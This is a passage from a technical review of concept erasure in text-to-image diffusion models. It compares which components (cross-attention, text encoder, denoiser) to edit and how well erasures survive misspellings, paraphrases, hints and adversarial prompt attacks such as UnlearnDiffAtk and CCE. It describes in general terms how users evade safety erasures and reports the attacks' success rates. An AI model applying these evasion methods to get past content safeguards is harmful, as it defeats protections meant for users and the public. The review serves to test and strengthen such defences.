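Here $F$ is the target's map, $F^{k_i}$ are the maps of the unrelated concepts, $F^{syn}$ is the synonym's map, and the constant $\tau$ is 0.07. As printed, this value falls when the target's map moves toward the synonym's, which is the opposite of the stated aim, so the published formula may contain a sign error.

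Another preservation loss trains the model to keep reproducing a few of its own images. Training alternates between an erasing step and a preserving step for 1,000 iterations. Each concept's LoRA takes up 3.57 MB, or about 0.9 million weights at four bytes each, less than 0.01% of Flux's 12 billion. Training still requires a large graphics card, and Gao and colleagues used one with 80 GB of memory. They can add several LoRAs together to erase several concepts, but each LoRA weakens as more are added, which they consider a problem from about ten concepts.

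Their ablation covers 100 celebrities, with 50 to erase and 50 to keep.

| Losses used | Accuracy on erased celebrities (%) | Accuracy on kept celebrities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD and attention | 15.3 | 82.1 |
| ESD and image preservation | 20.5 | 77.9 |
| ESD and contrastive | 16.1 | 85.6 |
| All except ESD | 15.8 | 80.2 |
| All four | 14.9 | 88.5 |

Removing the ESD loss barely weakened the erasure but lowered the score on the kept celebrities by eight points. The table has no row with only the attention loss removed, so that loss's contribution to the full method is unclear.

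### Component comparisons on Flux

The follow-up, *EraseAnything++*, comes closest to comparing ESD-x and ESD-u on Flux. Fan, Jiang and colleagues tested nudity erasure on the I2P prompts and image quality on 10,000 COCO captions. For styles, they measured the CLIP score between images and artists' names, with 100 artists to erase and 100 to keep. Their method trains the same text matrices as EraseAnything but replaces the alternating steps with one combined loss, which gives preservation more weight whenever the preservation loss rises too fast.

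| Method | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score on COCO | Erased artists | Kept artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Flux | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 | – | – |
| ESD-x | 506 | 23.08 | 28.44 | 20.89 | 21.21 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 22.48 | 28.07 | 19.66 | 19.55 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 356 | 24.26 | 27.43 | 29.63 | 28.90 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 | 21.31 | 25.70 |
| MACE | 256 | 24.15 | 29.52 | 22.59 | 28.58 |
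| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 | 30.24 | 20.73 | 26.91 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.67 | 30.35 | 20.71 | 27.32 |

The FID and COCO scores are from the models with nudity erased. The ESD-x row matches the row that Gao and colleagues earlier labeled ESD. To make the comparison fair, they moved ESD, UCE and MACE to the query and key matrices of the dual-stream blocks, so "ESD-x" here probably means ESD applied to those matrices.

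In a model without separate cross-attention layers, ESD-u removed 48% of the nudity detections and ESD-x only 16%. ESD-x removed 58% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the test by Lu, Wang and colleagues. The two tests may differ in their detector settings, but a drop this large suggests that ESD-x transfers badly to models without these layers. EraseAnything probably trains nearly the same kind of weights as ESD-x and removed 67%, so its added losses seem to matter a great deal.

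The style results differ more clearly from the U-Net findings. Forget-Me-Not hardly changed the styles, so its scores of about 29 roughly indicate what an unedited model would score. ESD-x lowered the scores of the artists it was supposed to spare to 21.21, nearly as low as the erased artists' 20.89. ESD-u did the same. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, protecting other styles had been the main reason to prefer ESD-x.

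On Flux, UCE removed the most nudity but did the most damage to ordinary images, whereas its edit was nearly harmless on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Fixed text vectors and CLIP's tendency to store a whole name in its last token both helped it there, and Flux has neither. The closed-form edits of Basu, Rezaei and colleagues failed similarly on DeepFloyd, which also uses T5. However, T5 may not be the only cause, because the Flux version of UCE also edits different matrices from the original.

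On ten everyday objects, ESD-u again erased slightly more than ESD-x (12.8% accuracy on the target concepts, against 14.5%) but preserved other concepts slightly less well (24.7% accuracy, against 25.3%). The same pattern held for abstract concepts such as styles and for relationships such as kissing. The preservation figures should be read with caution, because the two EraseAnything papers report them inconsistently. For methods that appear in both, the later paper lists preservation values about 65 points lower under the same description, while the erasure figures barely change.

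EraseAnything did less well in an independent test. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) erased three objects at a time from Flux.1 [dev], in ten combinations. Averaged over the ten, the unedited model drew the targets correctly 88% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy on erased objects (%) | Accuracy on other objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 23 | 69 |
| EraseAnything | 21 | 55 |
| Concept ablation | 2 | 61 |
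| Differential Vector Erasure | 3 | 72 |

EraseAnything erased about as much as ESD but damaged other objects more. Adding three LoRAs together may have weakened it, and the researchers were comparing it with their own method, which steers the sampler without changing the weights. Concept ablation erased far more than either EraseAnything or ESD. But it left over half of the nudity detections in the test by Fan and colleagues, so results for one kind of concept don't predict results for another.

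### Choosing blocks instead of layer types

When one operation does several jobs, a developer can choose by depth instead. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, rank a transformer's blocks by how much a concept's tokens contribute to the picture in each. For image token $i$ and text token $j$, the contribution in one block is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h} a^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \Big\rVert,$$

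where $h$ runs over the parallel attention heads, $a$ is the attention weight, $v$ the token's value vector and $W_o$ the output matrix. Unlike an attention map, this takes account of what the token delivers. With one head and an output matrix that preserves length, a weight of 0.3 on a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.6, more than a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1.

They average the scores over image tokens, prompts and random seeds, and select the $K$ highest-ranked blocks. They check the selection with a prompt swap like LocoGen's, replacing a prompt about Batman, for example, with a neutral one such as "a character walking through a desert". Flux needs two runs for this, one with each prompt, because its text vectors change from block to block. In the selected blocks, the text features from the neutral run replace those from the original run.

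The ranking needs no search over combinations of blocks. When erasing styles from PixArt-α, a transformer with 28 blocks, fine-tuning the best run of six adjacent blocks, found by trying every run, lowered the CLIP score by 0.0232. Fine-tuning the six highest-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.0194. The ranking was about 28 times faster than the search and nearly as good.

The best blocks differed between models and between concepts:

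- In SANA, which has 10 blocks, concepts were concentrated in a few of them, while PixArt-α spread them more widely.
- In Flux, changing the text in 2 of the 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters. Animals were spread over many more blocks.
- In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove about 80% of the artists' styles. Picasso typically needed six to eight, and Van Gogh about twelve.

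Zarei and colleagues suggest that detailed, textured styles occupy more blocks than abstract ones. They base this on GPT-4o's description of the groups and on sample images, so it is a plausible guess at best. The method also requires generating and scoring images to determine how many blocks a concept needs.

They then erased 30 artists' styles from PixArt-α with Kumari and colleagues' anchor objective, training either all 28 blocks or only the five top-ranked ones. After 200 steps, the two versions had erased the targets about equally well. The five-block version better preserved other artists' styles, had a better FID, and trained 15% to 20% faster with about 30% less memory. Both used the same objective, so the number of trained blocks explains these differences. But the experiment didn't include a version with five randomly chosen blocks, so it doesn't show that the ranking itself helped.

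PixArt-α also keeps separate cross-attention layers. Zarei and colleagues located concepts in Flux, which uses joint attention, but did not fine-tune it, so the benefit of training a few blocks is unproven for joint-attention models.

### What has only been tested on U-Nets

Some of the most informative component studies appear to have no equivalent on newer models. Xiang and colleagues' comparison of six sets of weights covers only Stable Diffusion 1.4, and nobody could repeat it exactly on Flux because self-attention and cross-attention share matrices there. A Flux version could keep the same objective and train the text matrices, the image matrices and the feed-forward layers in turn.

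The composition study by Komaei Koma and colleagues also used only Stable Diffusion 1.4, which failed many of the study's prompts before any edit. Flux follows complicated prompts much better, so it has more ability to lose, and the same test would measure the loss more reliably. The results on close neighbors (the dog-breed test) and on removing memorized images by training the whole denoiser also come from U-Nets.

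Li and colleagues listed 23 erasure methods and checked which models each method's paper or official code covered. Twenty covered Stable Diffusion 1, six covered Flux, and only two covered Stable Diffusion 3. Some newer methods avoid choosing which weights to fine-tune. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) masks selected neurons in flow-matching models instead. Other methods leave the denoiser unchanged. Lee and colleagues report that the CLIP encoder they modified to erase concepts works in Flux without further training.

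## Does the erasure hold for prompts that do not name the concept?

The erasure holds only partly. A cross-attention edit usually still works when a user misspells the name, but it only partly carries over to paraphrases. For prompts that merely hint at the concept, fine-tuning the rest of the denoiser with ESD's objective works better. In the largest test so far, all six methods failed on broad categories. Models edited to erase "vehicle" still drew vehicles almost as often as before when prompts asked for cars and buses.

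### Four ways to avoid a name

Suppose a developer has erased Van Gogh's style. A user can still ask for it in at least four ways:

- by misspelling the name, as in "Van Goh"
- by using a paraphrase, such as "the painter who cut off his ear"
- by naming something narrower or broader, such as *The Starry Night* or "Post-Impressionism"
- by hinting at the style, as in "a village under a swirling night sky, thick brushstrokes"

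The way each component works suggests how an edit to it should cope.

| Prompt | Token embedding | Text encoder weights | Key and value projections | Rest of the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled name | fails | probably holds | holds | holds |
| Paraphrase | fails | depends on the training prompts | partly holds | holds |
| Narrower or broader concept | fails | depends on the training prompts | partly holds | depends on the training images |
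| Hint | fails | mostly fails | mostly fails | holds best |

An embedding edit misses a misspelled name because the misspelling usually splits into different tokens. But if the original model still draws the concept from the misspelling, the text encoder must be turning those tokens into vectors close to the correct ones. An edit to the key and value projections should therefore still work on a misspelling, but its effect should fade as the wording becomes less similar to the name. Changes to the encoder's weights pass through several nonlinear layers, so their effect on other prompts is harder to predict. If the edit is to the other denoiser layers, the wording should matter little as long as it leads to images like those in training.

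### Misspelled names

Kumari and colleagues used their anchor objective to fine-tune the key and value projections, the token embedding or the whole U-Net. Their targets were Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2, anchored to "cat", "dog", "fish" and "robot", and four painters, anchored to generic painting styles.

For each target they also chose four neighbors that the model should still draw, such as Persian and Himalayan cats for Grumpy Cat, or BB8 and C-3PO for R2D2. They generated 200 images each of the target, the anchor and the neighbors, and used CLIP to check which concept each image resembled. They then repeated the test with small misspellings of the target's name that still made the original model draw the target.

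| Component | Removal of the target | Neighbors | Misspelled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and value projections | fast | slightly worse than with the embedding | erasure holds |
| Token embedding | fast, as good or slightly better | slightly better | the target often returns |
| Whole U-Net | slower, with similar sample images | no clear advantage reported | not discussed separately |

We would expect this result. The embedding edit looks like the best choice when prompts are spelled correctly, but it is the easiest to get around with a typo. Testing only correctly spelled prompts would have favored the wrong component.

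The evidence is limited because Kumari and colleagues published these scores as curves averaged over four targets, without a table. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each component, and their sample images come from 100 training steps for the key and value projections and 200 for the other two. Separate tuning is reasonable, since no single learning rate suits both a few vectors and 860 million weights, but it means the comparison is between three tuned training setups rather than between components alone. The full U-Net had a clear advantage only for memorized images.

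### Paraphrases and synonyms

Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-x on descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "a famous landmark of Paris". The edit removed only about half the towers from images whose prompts named the Eiffel Tower. The researchers conclude that ESD-x responds to the meaning of a phrase and does not overfit to its words, but the erasure carried over only partly from the descriptions to the name.

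A user who wants to get around an erasure works in the opposite direction, typing a description of a concept the developer erased by name. Gandikota and colleagues tried this too and report similar results, without figures. The two directions could still differ, because "a famous landmark of Paris" also fits Notre-Dame. It is therefore a vaguer training target than the name, and training on the name might affect the tower more strongly. Gandikota and colleagues did not repeat the test with ESD-u, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning the other layers would have blocked more paraphrases.

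Wei and colleagues' EMMA benchmark covers many more concepts. For each of 206 objects, celebrities, art styles, logos and kinds of inappropriate content, ChatGPT wrote ten synonyms or nicknames and ten descriptions. One description of the shoe brand Converse is "Black canvas high-tops feature the iconic star circle emblem." Human raters checked that the indirect prompts matched people's understanding of the concepts.

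Wei and colleagues found that most of the five erasure methods they tested were noticeably worse at suppressing a concept when the prompt didn't name it. They conclude that current methods remove concepts only superficially. Their result applies to current methods in general and doesn't isolate the effect of which component is fine-tuned.

### Narrower and broader concepts

After Kumari and colleagues replaced Van Gogh's style with generic painting, the model still painted *The Starry Night* when the prompt gave its title. Erasing the title as well solved the problem, but a developer would have to think of every famous title.

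A variant of their objective removed such paintings without the extra step. The standard version trains the model on noised pictures of the anchor, in this case ordinary paintings, while the variant uses pictures in Van Gogh's own style. The variant did slightly better on styles but worse on characters, where it did more harm to neighboring concepts. The two versions fine-tune the same component and differ in their training images, so fine-tuning a broader set of weights is not the only way to make an erasure reach further.

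Erasing something narrow can leave the broader concept intact. Gandikota and colleagues erased *The Starry Night* by training on an image of the painting, and the model's rendering of Van Gogh's general style hardly changed. Kumari and colleagues erased the combination "kids with guns" while using separate training images to protect "kids" and "guns" individually. Prompts for the combination then produced only children. The images' CLIP similarity to "kids" was 0.62, compared with 0.63 for the original model, while their similarity to "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52.

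*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* is the largest study of narrower concepts. It describes each of 79 everyday objects with an optional size, color and material. Each attribute has three options and can also be left out, so every object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car". After "car" is erased, the model should not generate a car for any of the 64.

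They also sorted the objects into eleven groups, so they could erase "vehicle" and then ask for a car or a red car. The table lists how often CLIP recognized each concept in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. RECE uses a closed-form edit similar to UCE's, and AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder.

| Method | Erased object, all 64 prompts (%) | Objects to keep (%) | Vehicles, after erasing "vehicle" (%) | Kitchen items, after erasing "kitchen" (%) |
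|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.7 | 92.2 | 95.7 | 94.5 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 94.2 | 63.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 95.4 | 62.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 91.6 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 94.8 | 65.7 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 94.0 | 66.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 93.2 | 64.9 |

The first column is surprising because all 64 prompts contain the erased word. After UCE, RECE, MACE or SPM erases "bird", sample images for "a bird" show no bird, but those for "a red bird" do. The erased object also appeared more often when prompts had more attributes. This is probably because CLIP gives "bird" a different vector after "red", and an edit fitted to the plain word covers only part of that vector.

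Forks, beds and toasters were the easiest objects to erase, but CLIP recognized them in only 37% to 38% of the unedited model's images, so there was little to remove.

Erasing a group's name did even less. For seven of the eleven groups, CLIP still recognized the erased group at least 80% of the time after every method. Some of this failure comes from the labels, which the researchers took from the COCO dataset and which include "outdoor", "indoor" and "sports". Few people would expect erasing "outdoor" to remove fire hydrants. But "vehicle", "animal" and "furniture" are ordinary words, and they had equally poor results. In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that existing methods work well on narrow, concrete concepts such as Pikachu or Elon Musk. A developer who wants to remove all vehicles should therefore list cars, buses, bicycles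 and the rest individually.

These results don't show which component is best to edit, because the methods have different objectives and the researchers don't say whether they used ESD-x or ESD-u. They also describe their study as limited to closed-form methods, although ESD and AdvUnlearn use gradual fine-tuning. Still, methods that edit cross-attention failed about as badly on "vehicle" as a method that edits the text encoder, which suggests that neither component alone connects a category to its members.

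### Prompts that only hint at the concept

Nudity is the usual test case because a prompt can lead to it without any explicit word. Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned ESD-u on the single word "nudity" and generated images for the 4,703 I2P prompts. With the strength parameter $\eta$ at 1, the number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134.

They also compared the two components directly by training ESD-x and ESD-u on that word with $\eta = 3$. Two classifiers checked the images: NudeNet and Q16, which detects inappropriate content in general and tends to flag too much. The table shows the share of images that at least one classifier flagged for each category of I2P prompts.

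| Category of prompts | Unedited model | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

In the "sexual" category, ESD-x removed about a third of the flagged images and ESD-u about two thirds. Even with $\eta = 1$, ESD-u lowered the rate to 0.16, which is lower than the rate for ESD-x with $\eta = 3$. Both methods used the same objective and training word, so the choice of component explains the difference.

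Both models were trained only on "nudity", yet ESD-u reduced the average rate across the other six rows from 0.41 to 0.24, while ESD-x reduced it only to 0.36. Some of the flagged images may have contained nudity, which would explain part of the drop. But ESD-u also damages unrelated objects, so it probably changes many images in ways that have little to do with nudity. A developer who wants a safer model might welcome this broader effect, but it means the erasure is not precise.

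I2P is also an imperfect test of prompts that only hint at a concept. Many of its prompts avoid explicit words but probably contain words, such as those about clothing or pose, whose text vectors overlap with those for nudity. An edit that acts only on the text can work on these prompts. MACE, which changes only keys and values, cut nudity detections on I2P by 85%, compared with 83% for ESD-u in the test above. HiRM-R, which trains only the first block of the text encoder, cut the share of images with nudity by about 90% on some of the I2P prompts.

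Text-side edits therefore fail on hints less often than predicted, at least when the hints rely on suggestive words. ESD-u's lead over ESD-x shows that the choice of component matters under ESD's objective, but other objectives can close the gap. A cleaner test would erase "car" and then use prompts like "rush hour in Los Angeles".

### Can varied training prompts replace a broader component?

Most methods train on a name or a few templates such as "a photo of" the target. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, argue that this covers only one point in a region of text vectors. When they add noise to a prompt's text vectors, the model still usually draws the concept. Their remedy, Diversified Unlearning, can be added to existing methods and takes a different form for each of two families of methods.

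For methods that train the noise prediction, such as ESD and concept ablation, Pham and colleagues put the target and its anchor into the same everyday contexts, such as waving or shaking hands. If the target is "Barack Obama" and the anchor is "a man", the model learns to treat Obama waving like a man waving. Both prompts in a pair contain the context, so the loss does not train the model to forget waving.

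The same approach fails for methods that edit the key and value projections using text vectors alone. The text encoder mixes the context into the vectors of the whole prompt, so erasing the vectors for "Barack Obama waving" also erases part of "waving". Pham and colleagues therefore keep the plain prompt and change only the vectors of the name. If $v$ is such a vector and $\bar m$ is the average of the vectors at the same position in the context prompts, the edit erases the blend

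$$\alpha v + (1-\alpha)\,\bar m$$

in place of $v$, and adds the contexts to the preserve list.

A short calculation shows what this does to the name itself. Let $a$ be the old output for the anchor and $b$ the old output for $\bar m$. If the edit meets both demands exactly, the blend now gives $a$ and $\bar m$ still gives $b$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the new output for $v$ must then be

$$\frac{a - 0.2\,b}{0.8} = 1.25\,a - 0.25\,b,$$

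which lies slightly beyond the anchor, on the side away from the contexts. The formula also averages the contexts before the edit. Unless the method draws new contexts during training, it still erases a single vector per token, so it gains less variety than the version for noise prediction.

Pham and colleagues report better erasure and better preservation for celebrities, objects, characters, nudity and artistic styles. For celebrities, GPT-score, their main erasure measure, improved by roughly 50%. They also found the edited models harder to attack with adversarial prompts. But every training context includes the concept's name, so the training covers more sentences that name Barack Obama but not descriptions such as "the first Black U.S. president", their own example of another way users might ask for him.

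A smaller experiment by Kumari and colleagues has the same limit. To erase Grumpy Cat, they generated 1,000 training images from 10, 50 or 200 prompts, and the erasure took hold faster with more prompts. Varied prompts are easy to add, since ChatGPT can write them, but the experiment shows only that they speed up training.

Adding words for other concepts extends an erasure to those concepts. Gandikota and colleagues also trained ESD-u at $\eta = 1$ on a list of twenty terms, including "violence", "blood" and "theft", instead of "nudity" alone. With the longer list, the share of flagged images fell from 0.41 to 0.16 for "shocking" prompts and from 0.37 to 0.24 for violence. For sexual prompts, which "nudity" alone already covered, the share stayed about the same, at 0.17 against 0.16.

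It also matters whether a developer erases the variants all at once or one after another. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* erased the 63 variants of "couch" that include an attribute, such as "red couch" and "large couch", and then prompted the models for "a couch". When all the variants were erased at once, the models edited with UCE, RECE, MACE and SPM still drew couches. Erasing them one after another worked much better, although the RECE and MACE models still drew something like a couch. When the variants of "teddy bear" were erased one after another, none of the four models drew a teddy bear.

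For closed-form edits, a simplified case suggests why. Suppose all 63 variants had the same text vector, of length 1, and the edit also penalized changes to the weights with strength $\lambda = 10$. A single edit for all of them would keep $\lambda/(\lambda+63)$ of the old output, or about 14%. In a sequence of 63 edits, each would keep $\lambda/(\lambda+1)$, or 91%, of what the previous one had left, and $0.91^{63}$ is about 0.2%. Each edit in the sequence is penalized only for changes from the latest weights, so earlier changes no longer count. By the same reasoning, the sequence should damage other concepts more, because nothing pulls the weights back to their original values. The reported results cover only how well the two methods erase the target, so the amount of damage is unknown.

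Varied prompts can therefore make up for a narrow component when the developer can list the wordings in advance, as with misspellings, nicknames, famous paintings or members of a category. They help less when there are too many wordings to list, because a long list can also degrade the images from ordinary prompts, as UCE's did with 500 artists. To cover "rush hour in Los Angeles" when erasing "car", the developer would also have to change what the model draws for "rush hour", which would harm pictures of crowded trains.

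The memorized images in Kumari and colleagues' study are the best evidence that varied training prompts are sometimes not enough. Fine-tuning the full U-Net still worked best there, even though the training prompts included paraphrases. None of these studies trained ESD-x on varied prompts and compared it with ESD-u on prompts that only hint at the concept, using the same objective and measuring the damage to other concepts. That experiment would show how much of ESD-u's advantage comes from the layers it fine-tunes and how much ESD-x could match with better training prompts.

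## Which erased component best resists adversarial prompts?

The text encoder resisted best in the one study that trained it and the U-Net with the same objective. When each was trained against adversarial prompts, an attack still produced nudity in 64.79% of cases with the edited U-Net and 21.13% with the edited encoder. But across methods, the objective matters more than the component, and some edits to the denoiser also resist attacks well. Most of the tests vary only the text, which favors the text encoder.

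Researchers find adversarial prompts by automated search, so an edit that works on ordinary prompts can still fail if the search finds even one wording that training missed.

### How AdvUnlearn trains

ESD trains on the concept's name and leaves other routes to the concept open. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, borrowed a remedy from image classification, where developers make a classifier more reliable by training it on the inputs it handles worst. Their method, AdvUnlearn, repeats two stages 1,000 times:

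1. Freeze the model and search for the prompt that currently does most to bring the concept back.
2. Freeze that prompt and update the chosen component so that the prompt stops working.

If $c_{adv}$ is the prompt from the first stage, the second stage minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c_{adv}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\tilde c,t)\rVert^2.$$

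The first term is ESD's negative-guidance loss with $\eta = 1$. The second penalizes any difference between the edited and original models' predictions for an ordinary prompt $\tilde c$. The ordinary prompts come from a list of 243, all of the form "a photo of [object]". A language model first removed prompts that might lead to the target concept. For nudity, $\gamma$ is 0.3, so an error on an ordinary prompt counts 30% as much as an equal error on the adversarial one.

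Without the protective term, adversarial training does a lot of damage to image quality. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the U-Net, the attack success rate for nudity fell from ESD's 73.24% to 43.48%, but FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48. Adding the protective term lowered FID to 19.88 but raised the attack success rate to 64.79%, reversing nearly three quarters of the improvement in robustness.

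### The same objective on the U-Net and the encoder

Zhang and colleagues then moved the training to the text encoder, partly because causal tracing had pointed to it.

| Objective | Component trained | Attack success rate (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | – | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| ESD with adversarial prompts, no protective term | U-Net | 43.48 | 26.48 |
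| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

The low attack success rate of 3.52% doesn't show successful erasure, because that model has an FID of 59.10 and has largely lost the ability to draw ordinary scenes too. Attack success rate doesn't distinguish precise erasure from general damage, and a model that produced only blank images would score 0%. Two other methods in the same study came close to that, producing similar pictures whatever the prompt. EraseDiff had a rate of 2.11% with an FID of 233.31, and ScissorHands, which resets and retrains the U-Net connections most sensitive to the target, had 7.04% with an FID of 128.53.

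The last two rows are the useful ones to compare because they differ only in the component. The encoder version was better on both measures. It also beat the U-Net version that had no protective term, so a different balance between erasure and protection would probably not have reversed the result.

The size of the gap is less certain, because the encoder's rate depends heavily on the settings. It was 13.18% with $\gamma$ at 0.1 and 36.63% with $\gamma$ at 0.7. The choice of protected prompts mattered even more. The rate was 21.13% with object names from COCO that the language model had filtered, 38.03% without the filter, and 51.41% with unfiltered names from ImageNet. Protecting a prompt about swimwear, for example, also protects some of what the edit should remove. FID stayed between 18.85 and 19.34 throughout. All these rates are below the U-Net's 64.79%, but Zhang and colleagues do not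 report a similar range for the U-Net, and better settings might have helped it too.

The composition study by Komaei Koma and colleagues showed that FID also misses some of the harm. One reason may be that each protected prompt names a single object, so the loss doesn't directly protect scenes that combine several. The encoder version's CLIP score on COCO captions was 0.290, compared with 0.311 for the unedited model and 0.302 for ESD.

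Training is also slow. The 1,000 rounds took 78.57 seconds each, or about 22 hours in total on one graphics card. A faster variant, which takes one search step per round instead of 30, needs a little over three hours, but it raised the attack success rate to 28.87% and FID to 19.92.

### How much of the encoder to train

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the encoder's layers they trained, starting from the first. For styles and objects, training one layer was enough. For nudity, training only the first few layers gave too little protection. Training more layers made the erasure more robust, but the CLIP score fell slightly with each addition.

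The result for styles and objects agrees with the causal tracing of Basu, Zhao and colleagues, and the result for nudity fits Lee and colleagues' view that nudity is a more abstract concept. But the nudity result doesn't show that every method needs to train many layers to erase nudity. HiRM trains only the first block, and in Lee and colleagues' tests the same attack revived nudity in 22.54% of cases for HiRM's random version and 19.01% for its semantic version. These rates are close to AdvUnlearn's, although the comparison is rough because the unedited model scored 78.17% in Lee and colleagues' tests and 100% in Zhang and colleagues'. Diff-QuickFix, which edits one matrix in that block, did much worse at 53.52%. The number of layers a developer has to train therefore depends on the training objective.

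### Results under a stronger attack

AdvUnlearn appears to erase styles and objects almost completely when the attacker can only enter text. UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack used for the figures above, recovered Van Gogh's style in 2% of cases after AdvUnlearn, compared with 36% after ESD and 96% after UCE. It recovered churches in 6% of cases after AdvUnlearn and 60% after ESD.

A stronger attack, Circumventing Concept Erasure (CCE), is not limited to inputs that correspond to real words.

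| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | CCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13 | 39.44 |
| Van Gogh's style | 2 | 28 |
| Church | 6 | 36 |
| Parachute | 14 | 48 |
| Tench (a fish) | 4 | 24 |
| Garbage truck | 8 | 44 |

The increase is largest for the concepts that seemed almost erased. The denoiser can still draw a garbage truck, and the encoder has learned to block typed prompts for one much better than other inputs that produce it. Two other text attacks succeeded less often than UnlearnDiffAtk on nearly every concept, so a developer who ran only those would have seen success rates between 0% and 6%. Zhang and colleagues report CCE results only for AdvUnlearn, so their results don't show whether other methods would resist it better or worse.

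### Defenses in the denoiser

*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to the key and value matrices. Its method, RECE, starts with UCE's closed-form edit. After that edit, the word "nudity" no longer produces its original keys and values, but other text vectors still produce nearly the same ones. RECE calculates the vector that comes closest to reproducing them, erases it too, and repeats. The whole edit takes 3.4 seconds and changes 2.23% of the U-Net's weights.

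Erasing these extra vectors carelessly ruins unrelated images, so RECE adds a penalty that keeps each one short. Gong and colleagues justify the penalty by proving that erasing a vector of length zero changes nothing. The proof covers only that case, but in their experiments a heavier penalty reduced the damage. They stopped after three rounds because later vectors no longer produced nudity and erasing them would only have harmed the model.

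On the I2P prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in images from the unedited model, 186 after UCE, 121 after ESD-u and 66 after RECE. FID, measured here against the original model's images, was 1.82 for UCE, 3.73 for ESD-u and 2.82 for RECE. The target word biases RECE toward removing female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. When Gong and colleagues prompted the original model with "nudity" alone, the detector counted 89 female body parts and one male. On I2P, RECE cut the female count from 204 to 8 and the male count from 56 to 10.

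RECE resists some attacks much better than others. Ring-A-Bell, which works without access to the edited model, succeeded against RECE in 13.38% of cases, compared with 33.10% for UCE and 69.72% for ESD-u. UnlearnDiffAtk, which adapts its prompts to the edited model, succeeded in 65.49% of cases, compared with 79.58% for UCE and 66.20% for ESD-u. Erasing a few extra vectors seems to protect against a fixed set of prompts, but a new search can still find prompts that work.

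*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts a small network, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. The erasers amount to 0.37% of the U-Net's parameters. Each one adds a correction to the layer's output, so it works on image features that already contain information from the prompt. Training uses ESD's target and alternates with a search for prompts that revive the concept, much as in AdvUnlearn.

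A second loss keeps the correction local. The original model's attention maps for the concept's name give a mask $M$, which is 1 where the concept appears and 0 elsewhere. If $o^l$ is the eraser's output in layer $l$ of $L$ layers, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert o^l\odot(1-M)\rVert^2.$$

A correction of 0.5 in the background adds 0.25 to the sum, and the same correction on the concept itself adds nothing.

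Huang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used paraphrases that ChatGPT wrote, so the test measures resistance to ordinary rewording, not to adversarial prompts.

| What they trained | Erased class still drawn (%) | Other classes drawn correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, ESD's target | 39.4 | 75.2 |
| Erasers only, ESD's target | 34.9 | 77.4 |
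| Erasers with the mask loss | 26.3 | 79.8 |
| Erasers with adversarial prompts | 20.9 | 76.2 |
| Erasers with both | 17.6 | 82.1 |

Fine-tuning a different component while keeping ESD's target improved erasure by 4.5 points. Training the same erasers against adversarial prompts improved it by another 14 points, so in this test the training prompts mattered more than the choice of component.

P4D, another attack that searches for prompts, revived nudity in 31.2% of cases after Receler and 54.3% after ESD. Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack and got 19.72% for AdvUnlearn and 71.27% for ESD. AdvUnlearn's improvement over ESD is larger, but Receler's FID was 14.10 against 14.27 for the unedited model, so by that measure it did not reduce image quality. Receler's protection varies by concept, as Ring-A-Bell revived nudity in only 1.1% of cases but violence in 59.2%.

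Adversarial training barely helped the U-Net in AdvUnlearn, but it helped a great deal in Receler, where the trainable part was small and a mask protected the background. AdvUnlearn's weak U-Net result may therefore be partly due to how it protected other images.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, SalUn, which retrains selected U-Net weights, resisted attacks on nudity better than AdvUnlearn, with an attack success rate of 11.27%. However, its image quality was worse, with an FID of 33.62. Its resistance also varied widely by object, with attack success rates from 14% for the tench to 74% for the parachute.

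### Several attacks on many methods

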